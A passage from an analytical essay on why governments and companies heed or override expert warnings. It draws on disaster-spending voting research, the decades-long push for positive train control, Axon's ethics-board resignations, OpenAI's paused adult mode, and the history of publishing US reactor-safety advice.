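Comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would avoid gives the right answer only if the person deciding cares about both, and often the loss would fall on somebody else. In the driverless-bus example, the new sensors cost 10 million and the accidents would cost 100 million. Suppose the manufacturer has to pay for the sensors, but injured pedestrians could recover only 8 million from it in court. The manufacturer would then lose money by installing the sensors, even if it knew the accidents were coming.

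The minister has a similar problem. If she insists on new sensors, she visibly delays the buses she promised by spring, while the accidents might not happen until her successor is in office. If the sensors work, nobody will know which pedestrians they saved, so she is blamed for the delay but gets no credit for preventing accidents. This assumes that voters judge politicians by what they can see. A large American study of natural disasters tested something close to that assumption.

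### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, sorted federal disaster programmes into two groups. Relief programmes pay out after a disaster, for example to farmers who have lost crops. Preparedness programmes pay for things like flood defences and earthquake planning. They added up both kinds of spending in almost every American county over the three years before each presidential election from 1988 to 2004, and compared the totals with the vote for the president's party. Their regression tested, in effect, whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual. It controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, lasting differences between counties and nationwide swings.

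| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | Up 0.77 percentage points when relief rises from $1 to $10 per resident | No detectable effect |
| Effect on later disaster damage | No detectable effect | $7.37 less damage per dollar within one election cycle, and about $15 less in the long run |

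At these rates, the president's party gained about one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimate for preparedness was slightly below zero, and even the top of its margin of error is less than a sixth of the estimate for relief. Voters may have rewarded preparedness a little, but far less than they rewarded relief.

The estimate of how much damage preparedness prevents is much less certain. The study's margin of error runs from about $1.60 to $13 of damage prevented per dollar spent, within one election cycle. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably prevent less damage because governments tend to start with the most urgent ones. Still, even the lowest figure in that range is more than the dollar spent.

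Presidents seem to have responded to these incentives. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more relief, about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the vote. Preparedness spending was not related to votes or recent damage.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. They found little support for the idea that voters give a president no credit for projects that finish under the next one, because voters did not reward projects completed within a single term either. Nor did voters seem to care only about the last few months before an election, since spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over three years. Large preparedness projects did no better than small ones. The best-supported explanation was that voters reward money paid to them personally. Direct payments to individuals won votes, while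 relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris did not. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so the study can't show whether voters would have rewarded such payments.

The researchers also suggested that voters can't see the damage a project prevented, but they did not test this directly. This explanation is closest to the minister's problem, since a successful precaution against a new technology also has no visible result.

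A disaster can change voters' priorities for a while. In January 2005 experts described the weak levees of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, including large majorities in places that the work would hardly protect. The effect can also fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding, and by mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as the top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, but that can hardly explain such a large drop.

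Politicians may earn some credit for prevention if they make it visible. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of up to a million dollars to plan with local businesses and residents. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 percentage points more in those counties than elsewhere. The researchers call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage.

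The study covers presidents spending public money, but heeding a warning about technology often means making companies spend their own. Companies notice that cost even if voters don't.

### Positive train control

After two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, on 20 August 1969, killing four people and injuring 43, the NTSB recommended automatic train control, according to KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*, an Associated Press report. The modern version, positive train control, uses satellite positioning and radio to follow each train. It warns the driver when, for example, the train is approaching a speed restriction too fast, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The board's chairman, Sumwalt (2018), told Congress that it is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where people are working,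 and trains passing through a switch left in the wrong position.

The board asked for the system for decades, and in its fact sheet *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* (2015) it complained that more than 45 years had passed since it first recommended a forerunner. It also counted the accidents it had investigated that the technology would have prevented. By December 2017 these accidents had killed 298 people, injured 6,763 and caused nearly $385 million in property damage. By February 2019 the count had reached about 150 accidents, 303 deaths and 6,800 injuries, according to FreightWaves and CNN (2019). The board was campaigning for the system and decided for itself which accidents to count, but it is fairly easy to tell whether a train ran past a red signal or took a curve too fast.

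The railways objected to the cost and said that the technology was difficult to install. The board's own figures suggest that the cost objection had some merit. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, close to the value that American transport regulators use, the 303 deaths come to about $3 billion over 50 years. If the injuries together were as costly as the deaths, the total with property damage is about $6.4 billion, or roughly $130 million a year. A system that lasted 20 years and prevented every such accident would save about $2.6 billion. According to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, the board acknowledged that railways were spending billions to install the system. On this narrow measure, it may well have cost more than it saved. The calculation leaves out accidents worse than any in the record, such as a collision involving a train full of toxic chemicals in the middle of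 a town.

The railways were also poorly placed to make this judgment for everyone. They would have paid for the whole system, while the people who died were passengers and crew members, about six a year across the country. Any one railway could go for years without such an accident. For almost four decades the board could only recommend the system, and no law required the railways to install it everywhere.

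On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train ran past a red signal in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing twenty-five people. The driver had been sending text messages. Within five weeks, the Rail Safety Improvement Act became law. It required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

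The Chatsworth crash had a large effect on the timing of the requirement, which would probably have come later or in a weaker form without it. But Congress had already been working on a rail safety bill, and the board's long campaign had given legislators a specific remedy to adopt when the public wanted one. Without the board, Congress might have settled for a ban on drivers using phones.

The law didn't end the argument over cost. In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia far too fast and derailed, killing eight people. The railways had asked for more time, again citing expense and technical problems, and five months after the crash Congress still extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with a further extension to the end of 2020 for railways that had made enough progress. By the third quarter of 2018, five railways had still installed less than 95% of the hardware. Metroforensics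 (2018), a blog that reproduces a text by the board, reports 22 preventable accidents, 29 deaths and more than 500 injuries since the 2008 law.

In the same text, the board objected that the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, had approved exceptions for some main lines, including some that carried passengers. Jennifer Homendy, then a board member and later its chairwoman, told CNN in 2019 that there should be no more extensions. At the end of December 2020, 51 years after the Darien collision, the regulator announced that the system was working on every line where the law required it.

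FreightWaves' *NTSB urges rail industry to take positive train control to the next level* reports that in 2023 Homendy called positive train control "a safety win" while asking for more. The railways had spent years asking for delays, but their trade group now said they were "maintaining and advancing" the system, according to Carrier Management (2023). Once the railways had paid for it, they had little reason to oppose it.

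### Axon's drones

Companies don't face voters, but customers, investors, employees and courts can all make it expensive for them to ignore a warning. Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022. In their Policing Project statement, they wrote that for a time they had seen their influence in the company's decisions, such as keeping facial recognition off its body cameras. They also wrote that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice before, and that they had joined knowing they could only advise.

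The board voted 8–4 against a limited trial of Taser drones a few weeks before a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, on 24 May 2022. Nine days after the shooting, Axon announced its plan for drones in schools. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that the world needed something better. According to Fortune (2022), the drone would stun the attacker and could ram him if that failed.

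Smith believed that holding the drone back could mean losing lives it might have saved, so he was not simply putting sales ahead of safety. The departing members agreed that something had to be done about mass shootings, but said that far less harmful alternatives existed. They also suspected the company of "trading on the tragedy", which Smith denied. Whatever his motives, Axon stood to gain sales and publicity, while pupils and teachers would have been under camera surveillance and at risk from any drone that targeted the wrong person.

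Barry Friedman, the board's chairman, told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board. He also questioned the hurry, since Axon's own best estimate was that nothing would be ready for a couple of years. Smith said he wanted a public conversation about school safety. Friedman replied that this amounted to "jumping over the head of the board", according to an Associated Press story carried by Fronteras Desk.

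Axon paused the project within four days of announcing it. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) quotes the company as saying that it had meant the announcement to start a conversation. Smith called it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. By the time of the pause, the disagreement had become public and the company was losing advisers whose names had helped it look responsible. The board's vote doesn't explain the pause, since Axon had known about it for weeks, and neither does an accident or technical fault, since the drone didn't exist yet.

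Outside critics were attacking the plan at the same time, so it's impossible to say how much the resignations contributed to the pause. Axon also gave up little by pausing, because the product was years from sale and the company could return to the idea later without asking the members who had left. Those members had used up their influence by resigning, since they could do so only once.

### OpenAI's adult mode

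OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside researchers on 14 October 2025 to advise it on mental health and healthy uses of AI. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states the limits of the council's role: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Hours later the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The announcement surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Altman argued that the company should "treat adult users like adults" and also suggested that the feature would help growth and revenue.

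The company briefed the council on its plans in January 2026, and the members reportedly opposed them unanimously. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would find ways to access the chats. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after becoming intensely attached to ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Before they objected, OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead. This account depends on the newspaper's sources, since neither the council nor OpenAI has published a record of the meeting. If it is accurate, the warning counts as "read and rejected" on the five-step scale.

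OpenAI had answers to some of the objections. It planned to allow only text, without erotic images, voice or video, and to keep blocking scenes of abuse. It said it was training its models to discourage users from depending on them exclusively, and that it would study the long-term effects (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*). To keep minors out, it relied on software that guesses a user's age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software uses signals such as the user's stated age, the age of the account and the time of day the person is active. If the software is unsure, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for minors, which an adult can lift by taking a selfie for an identity-checking service.

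The Journal reported that this software at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so the software could have let through about 12 million of them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that none would ever be foolproof. That may be true, but the council had not asked how OpenAI compared with its competitors. OpenAI could have let fewer minors through by treating more adults as minors or by requiring proof of age from everyone who wanted the feature. Either choice would probably have lost it some adult users, while the harm from a lenient system would have fallen on teenagers.

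OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying that it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users but that adult mode was still coming. Later that month it put the project on hold indefinitely, which a spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times, according to Business Today (2026). The company said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, subjects close to the council's concerns.

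The other reasons for the retreat were at least as strong. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), based on the Financial Times report, describes three of them:

- **A technical fault.** OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers trained them on data that included it, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest, which proved hard to filter out.
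- **Doubts among staff.** Some employees couldn't see how the feature fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity.
- **Investors.** Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says that the investors' criticism and the resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive.

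The council may still have had an indirect influence. The Journal reported its objections between the postponement and the indefinite hold, so investors and staff, who raised some of the same concerns, could have read them there. But the council had been just as clear in January, when OpenAI carried on. If OpenAI tracked how often it accepted the council's advice, this case would count as a success, even though other people's objections seem to have mattered more.

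The lawsuits may matter most in determining who pays. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just told investors that the suits were among the biggest risks to its business. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company wrote that a court had combined a number of these cases into one proceeding in California and that lawyers planned to file more. Harm that would otherwise have fallen on users and their families could now cost the company money. Erotic chats that deepened users' attachment to ChatGPT could have increased that liability, which gave investors a financial reason to share the council's concern.

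OpenAI's adult content option for ChatGPT has no launch date, but the company hasn't cancelled it. In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted explicit requests but that OpenAI had not ruled out allowing them. Protecting minors also remains difficult. In August, OpenAI began trying to move all young users automatically into a stricter version of ChatGPT (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). By October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media had tested the version for teenagers and found that its safeguards weren't working as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

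## Legal force, publication and the duty to reply

Lawsuits and lost customers penalize decision-makers who ignore a warning, but only after the harm or scandal. Procedural rules can make a warning harder to ignore while the decision is still open. How much harder depends on who may read the advice and whether anyone has to answer it.

| Design | Example | What an override costs |
|---|---|---|
| Secret advice | US reactor safety committee before 1957 | Nothing in public, unless somebody discloses the advice |
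| Published advice, no duty to reply | The same committee under a 1957 law | Opponents, reporters and courts can quote the objection |
| Published advice with a duty to reply | US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | The department must put its refusal and its reasons in writing |
| Binding opinion | Malta's data protection authority, on research with health data | The researchers must change the project or give it up |

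American nuclear regulation is a useful case for studying the effects of publication, because Congress changed the rules for one committee after one dispute.

### A reactor near Detroit

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Its five commissioners wanted private companies to build the first power stations, but many Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build them if industry was slow. Each new construction permit therefore helped show that the commission's approach was working. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that officials found it easier to assume that the safety problems would be solved than that the reactors would be built.

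The commission took safety advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The physicist Edward Teller, who had chaired its predecessor, said his committee was "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". The Advisory Committee's reports were internal papers.

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A fast breeder runs on fast neutrons, which most reactors slow down. It uses the spare neutrons to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, so it can make at least as much fuel as it burns. Liquid sodium carries away the heat, and it can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

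The committee worried most about how such a reactor behaves as it heats up. In a stable design the chain reaction weakens when the core gets hotter. Tests on a small experimental breeder in Idaho had shown that under some conditions the reaction strengthened instead, which could make the reactor impossible to control. On 29 November 1955 scientists were studying this effect when an operator misunderstood an order and used the slower of two shutdown methods, and part of the core melted within two seconds.

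The committee met on 3 June 1956 and sent the commission a letter three days later. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, describes the letter. The committee knew of no facts or calculations that showed the reactor to be unsafe at the site, but it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the plant could run there without danger to the public. It wanted proof that the Idaho instability could not occur in the new design, evidence that the building would contain a meltdown, and faster work on a larger experimental breeder, the closest thing to a prototype. Even then, it thought it "impossible to say" whether the answers would come in time for the company's schedule.

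All the members had agreed to this wording, but their opinions were quite different. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, told officials that he was about 95% confident that the experiments would give enough assurance, while some of his colleagues were as low as 50%. Like the BSE scientists three decades later, the committee had described a doubt without recommending a decision. It did not say in the letter whether the commission should refuse the construction permit, and Brooks wrote that he did not know.

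### The fight over the letter

More than a month before the committee met, the company had scheduled its groundbreaking ceremony for 8 August. On 28 June the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend, although his agency had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the conclusions of the committee's letter into the subcommittee's record. He was arguing for more research money, but the letter also worried him, and he went to see Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the agency.

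Anderson asked for the letter. The commission's officials didn't want to release it, and some of their objections were reasonable. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, said he had misread the letter until he discussed it with the committee's members. He said his staff and the committee usually argued until both were satisfied, so a letter read apart from that exchange would mislead people. Commissioner Willard Libby was more candid, and feared trouble when the commissioners had to decide "contrary to the advice of our advisory committee". His remark is fairly direct evidence that officials expected publication to make it harder to overrule the committee.

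The commission eventually sent Anderson the letter with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and his staff sent it back. The commission also refused to give a copy to the governor of Michigan, where the reactor would be built.

Secret advice still had some effect. On 11 July, clearly in response to the committee's letter, the company added a test programme to its application with many of the experiments the committee wanted. The licensing staff agreed that nobody could yet vouch for the reactor's safety, but they thought the problems could be solved before it was ready to run. In early August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They inserted the word "conditional" to stress that the company had to settle the safety questions before getting an operating licence. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that they would not normally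 issue a permit on these terms, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. Murray asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but his colleagues refused.

A week later the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his members that the commission had not gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to further research. On the five-step scale the case fits "partly adopted", because the company promised tests but kept the site and the schedule, and the commission postponed the committee's main question until after the company had built the plant.

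### What the Supreme Court upheld

Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo petitioned the commission on 31 August to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. They also had political motives, since organised labour favoured public power stations over private ones. But an official of the car workers' union urged its president to intervene, citing the committee's letter as evidence that the reactor was years away from being shown to be safe. If Murray had said nothing, the unions would have had much less evidence. The commission released the full letter in October, after it had issued the permit and received the petitions.

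After long hearings, the commission kept the permit in force. In June 1960 a federal appeals court set that decision aside and ordered construction to stop within 15 days, but the company obtained a stay and continued building. A year later the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court, seven to two.

According to the official summary of *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld two-step licensing of nuclear reactors. To permit construction, the Atomic Energy Commission needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type proposed could run safely at the site. It could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the plant. The commission also didn't have to show "compelling reasons" for putting a reactor near a large city. The Court did not decide whether this reactor was safe, and it gave the advisers'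 doubts no legal force of their own.

The majority reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve current problems during construction. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought the problems should be solved before construction began. Once a company has spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". This is Collingridge's point about technologies that have become expensive to change, applied to a single reactor. Judge Warren Burger had rejected the argument in the lower court because he refused to believe that the commission would declare a reactor safe without solid evidence just to rescue the investors. The ruling protected the public as long as Burger was right, but the company's spending made it harder for the commission to reject the finished reactor than it would have been to refuse a permit in 1956.

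### Congress makes the advice public

Anderson responded to the permit by ordering a study of how the commission licensed reactors. His staff asked whether reports on reactor safety should be public. Price thought that publication would make the reports less candid, and Libby thought that good experts might refuse to serve. The congressional staff answered that it was unreasonable to think the committee would change its findings just because other people would read them. When McCullough telephoned the committee's members, they agreed to let Congress see the reports it had asked for, but most did not want this to become routine.

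Vance, who had voted for the permit, changed his mind about secrecy. By November 1956 he was arguing that safety reports differed from other internal papers, and that much of the public thought the agency was needlessly secretive. In December the commission decided to publish a notice and a staff analysis before it issued a permit, partly because it hoped to avoid legislation.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957) established the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards by statute, with up to 15 members, and required it to review every application for a licence to run a power reactor or a test reactor. The committee's report had to go into the record of the application and be available to the public, except for classified material. The Atomic Energy Commission also had to hold a hearing on each application. The commission disliked these requirements, but according to Walker and Wellock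 it muted its objections because Senator Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which gave reactor owners $500 million of government insurance on top of the $60 million that private insurers would offer.

The three sections on licensing contain no duty to follow the committee's advice, or even to answer it. But Congress did remove the option of overriding the committee without anyone noticing.

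### Whether publication changed decisions

*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, a Columbia University study (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), gives several examples of advice that had an effect after 1957. In 1959 the committee wrote that it could not consider a new type of reactor at Piqua, Ohio, to be "without undue public hazard" unless the plant had a more substantial containment system, and the applicant accepted this. In 1964 the committee's concern that a control rod might shoot out of the core at the Connecticut Yankee plant led to design changes in large water-cooled reactors. In 1966 the committee observed that too little thought had gone into emergency plans, and this eventually led to minimum requirements for them.

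The Piqua case makes the best comparison with Detroit, since both involved an untried type of reactor and a committee that was not satisfied. At Piqua the applicant changed the design, whereas at Detroit the company promised to find out more. Publication may have helped, because an applicant who refused would have had to defend itself against a public finding at a public hearing. But the committee's advice was also worded differently. It named the one thing that would remove its objection, a stronger containment, which a company could buy, whereas no amount of money could have answered the Detroit committee's questions in 1956. Two cases can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of the wording, and the examples come from authors who think the committee valuable, one of whom, Richard Meserve, used to chair the agency it advises.

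Some of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted on 5 October 1966, ten years after the letter. The accident is weaker evidence of harm from ignoring the warning than it looks, because the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had withdrawn the warning by then. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), the committee wrote that experiments since the letter, including work on fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union, had removed its earlier reservations, and it approved operation at very low power. In November 1964 it approved operation at up to 200 megawatts of heat.

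The accident at Enrico Fermi 1 seems to have had a different cause from the one the advisers had feared. Their 1956 letter had concentrated on instability and containment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) lists the changes made to prevent a repeat, chiefly guards at the inlets where the sodium coolant enters the fuel assemblies, which suggests a problem with the coolant's flow. The committee judged that the reactor could restart for a demonstration at full power.

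A few weeks after the committee sent its letter, Brooks wrote that the real argument for a prototype was that new technologies always produce surprises, many of them in seemingly trivial details, and that experiments on known problems would not reveal them. He put this in a letter for the file because he felt the earlier discussion had not covered it. The commission could therefore address every specific objection in the committee's letter and still face the kind of surprise Brooks described.

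Publishing a report also doesn't reveal the disagreement behind it. In the 1960s the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the commission's chairman that it held all its discussions in private, including those with applicants, and that the public saw only its reports, usually short letters giving its conclusions. A reader of such a letter could not have learned that one member was 95% confident and another 50%. The committee is more open now. Bowen and colleagues report that over four recent fiscal years, 55% of its meetings were fully open to the public and another 38% were partly open.

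### When somebody has to answer

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's regulatory successor, has gone further than the 1957 law. When the committee recommends an action, NRC staff publicly explain what they will change or why they see no need to change anything. The commissioners settle any remaining disagreement.

By the committee's own count, the agency had carried out or would carry out about 85% of its fiscal 2023 recommendations in full, and the rest in part. Like the acceptance rates discussed earlier, this figure doesn't measure how hard the advice was to follow, and it includes promised work as well as finished work. The licensing files show more clearly what a reply involves.

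Since 2000 the agency has approved six sites for new reactors before any construction. The committee recommended a change at only one, Grand Gulf in Mississippi, where it wanted the staff to be more explicit about the danger of explosions from accidents on the river. The staff asked the applicant for more information and analysis, and put the result in their final safety report. That report came 3.7 months after the committee's, compared with an average of 2.7 months at the other five sites, so answering the recommendation properly seems to have added about a month.

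Many of the replies had no recommendation to address. For the eight combined licences issued since 2000, which cover both construction and operation, the staff replied to the committee in an average of 1.4 months. Some replies described what the staff or the developer would do, and others only acknowledged that the committee had not recommended any action. These acknowledgements are a harmless formality and added little time to proceedings that lasted seven years on average. The 2024 case of a test reactor called Hermes 2, whose final safety report appeared two days after the committee's, is harder to interpret. The committee had asked for no changes, so the staff needed no more time. But if agencies plan on two days, a committee that finds a problem late will be holding up a finished document.

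The clearest sign that published criticism can lead to changes comes from the small reactors designed by NuScale Power. In 2020 the committee concluded that the design was safe enough to build, but it listed several issues that might still matter and asked to review them again. One was that the boron in the cooling water, which helps keep the chain reaction in check, could become diluted. When NuScale applied in 2022 for approval of a more powerful version, it had changed the design to deal with the issues, and the committee recommended approval. The reply procedure didn't force the change, since NuScale came back for its own reasons, but the company knew from the published list what the committee would ask about.

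### Refusing in writing

The NTSB has a stronger right to an answer because a statute entitles it to a reasoned reply within 90 days. But a department can satisfy the law by refusing, even for poor reasons. The board's long list of open recommendations with unacceptable responses shows that a department can reply without doing what the board recommended.

In those cases the reply has become a formality, which is more serious than it was with the NRC's acknowledgements because there was something to answer. The department meets its deadline, the board grades the answer as unacceptable, and the recommendation stays open. The procedure sets out no next step, but it does leave a dated record of who refused what. The board can compare that record with later accidents, as it did for decades with automatic train control, though it took the Chatsworth collision to make Congress act.

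In its reply to the Council of State on SyRI, its fraud-detection system, the Dutch government kept its decision on how much data the system could use. But the minister also used the reply to correct an earlier assurance to parliament and commit himself to a safeguard that the court later found inadequate. A one-line refusal would have given the court and the claimants less to examine.

A duty to reply works this way only if someone who can act reads the replies. The SyRI case reached a judge, but the lower house received the minister's answer only after the government had adopted the decree. A department that gives the NTSB an unsatisfactory answer faces only another letter from the board unless a member of Congress takes an interest.

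### More than advice

Binding force is much more effective than advice at changing a particular decision. The Dutch data protection authority got its way over SyRI's forerunner, where it could threaten a penalty, but not over the SyRI bill, on which it could only advise. However, making a running system comply with existing law is also a narrower demand than dropping a bill.

Giving every committee a veto, however, would change what the committees say. Brooks told the commission's officials that he thought the reactor committee had a duty to take the most conservative position on the danger to the public. The commissioners could then decide what probability of an accident to accept, given the programme's importance to the country. Experts can be that cautious when others make the final choice. With a veto, they would have to weigh the reactor's value as well, which they have no special competence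 to judge, or block almost anything new. The members who were only 50% confident in 1956 could have stopped the Detroit plant for years, though by 1962 the committee itself thought its doubts had been resolved.

The reactor committee never had a veto, but the 1957 law gave it duties that only Congress can remove. In May 2025 the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* directed that the committee's staff and functions "be reduced to the minimum necessary" to meet its statutory obligations. An advisory body that existed only by executive decision would have had no statutory duties to limit such cuts. The NRC's web page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* lists the committee's remaining duties, which are to review and report on new reactors and proposed safety standards.

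Several current proposals would reduce the number of applications the committee reviews. A 2024 bill would limit it to applications that the commission considers novel or a significant safety concern, and a draft bill would limit it to those that the commission chooses to refer. The Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, has suggested deleting the section of the law that requires a review of every application. As Bowen and colleagues point out, that section also requires the reports to be published, so deleting it would allow secret advice again, whether or not the laboratory intended this.

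There is a reasonable case for fewer reviews. The tenth copy of an approved reactor probably doesn't need the same scrutiny as the first, and each committee report costs very roughly $200,000, not counting the time of applicants and agency staff. But it matters more who decides which applications to skip. If the commissioners decide, they will rely partly on their own technical staff, who might prefer that nobody examined their work. In 1975 the NRC itself proposed letting the committee choose. Congress didn't adopt the idea, but Bowen and colleagues want to revive it because it would save the same time and money without letting an agency avoid a warning by not asking for one.

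## What happens to bodies that give unwelcome advice

A law can keep an advisory body in existence without giving it money or members. Most advisory bodies have even less protection than the reactor committee, and the people they advise set their budgets, appoint their members and write their terms of reference.

A decision-maker who can close an advisory body or replace its members can deal with unwelcome advice without having to override it. She may not need to use either power, because the members know she has them and may soften their advice so that the body survives.

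Softening advice can be reasonable rather than cowardly. Suppose the engineers in the driverless-bus example expect to write one warning a year for ten years, and the minister usually heeds three in ten. This year she has promised to introduce the buses. If the engineers warn against them, there is a 40% chance that she gives way and a 50% chance that she abolishes the committee. If they keep quiet, they can expect her to heed 2.7 warnings over the following nine years. If they speak up, they can expect 0.4 successes this year and half of the 2.7 later, or 1.75 in all. They should speak only if this warning matters more than about 3.4 ordinary ones. But nearly the same calculation applies the next time a warning would embarrass the minister, so the committee may last for years by giving only advice that she doesn't mind.

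### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the experts in government departments. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees often took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". In 23 years OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). It worked on requests from congressional committees but released its finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time (*The Scientist*, 1995).

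Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and voted to withdraw funding from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It closed on 29 September 1995 with a full-time staff of 143, according to its closing notice (1996). The official reasons were to shrink the government and avoid duplication. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Senate Republican committee as saying that many of OTA's duties "could probably be picked up by the Congressional Research Service". Critics also called OTA's reports slow, costly and sometimes biased.

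Some defenders of OTA suspected that Congress closed it in revenge for reports it published in the 1980s. Those reports doubted that the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, would work as promised, which angered the plan's supporters. The evidence for this motive is weak. The last of the reports was about seven years old when the office closed in 1995, and the objections raised that year closely resembled those that opponents had made in the late 1960s and early 1970s, before the office had published anything. The charge that OTA was biased is more consistent with retaliation, but the new majority had promised smaller government, which gave it a reason to start by cutting one of Congress's own offices even without a grudge.

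Later events weakened the argument that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated other bodies' work. GAO, Congress's auditor and one of the bodies that were supposed to take over from OTA, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a new science office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, almost the size of OTA's old staff. Congress may have sincerely believed in 1995 that others were doing the same job, but it later paid to rebuild much of what it had cut.

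Moving the work to the Congressional Research Service would also have made unwelcome findings easier to keep quiet. OTA had to make its findings known to all members of Congress, whereas the research service need not share an answer with anyone but the member who asked, according to *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group CSRL.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so the office still exists on paper. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. The law could not protect OTA because Congress also controlled its budget.

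### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major hacks, much as the NTSB investigates crashes. Its members were officials and private experts. In late 2024 it began examining how Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into nine American telecoms companies (Cybersecurity Dive).

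On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of homeland security ended all current memberships on the department's advisory committees. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) quotes the memo, which gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as the reason and told outgoing members they were welcome to reapply. Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against 'misuse of resources'* (2025) cites three people familiar with the matter, who described the terminations as part of a cost-cutting drive.

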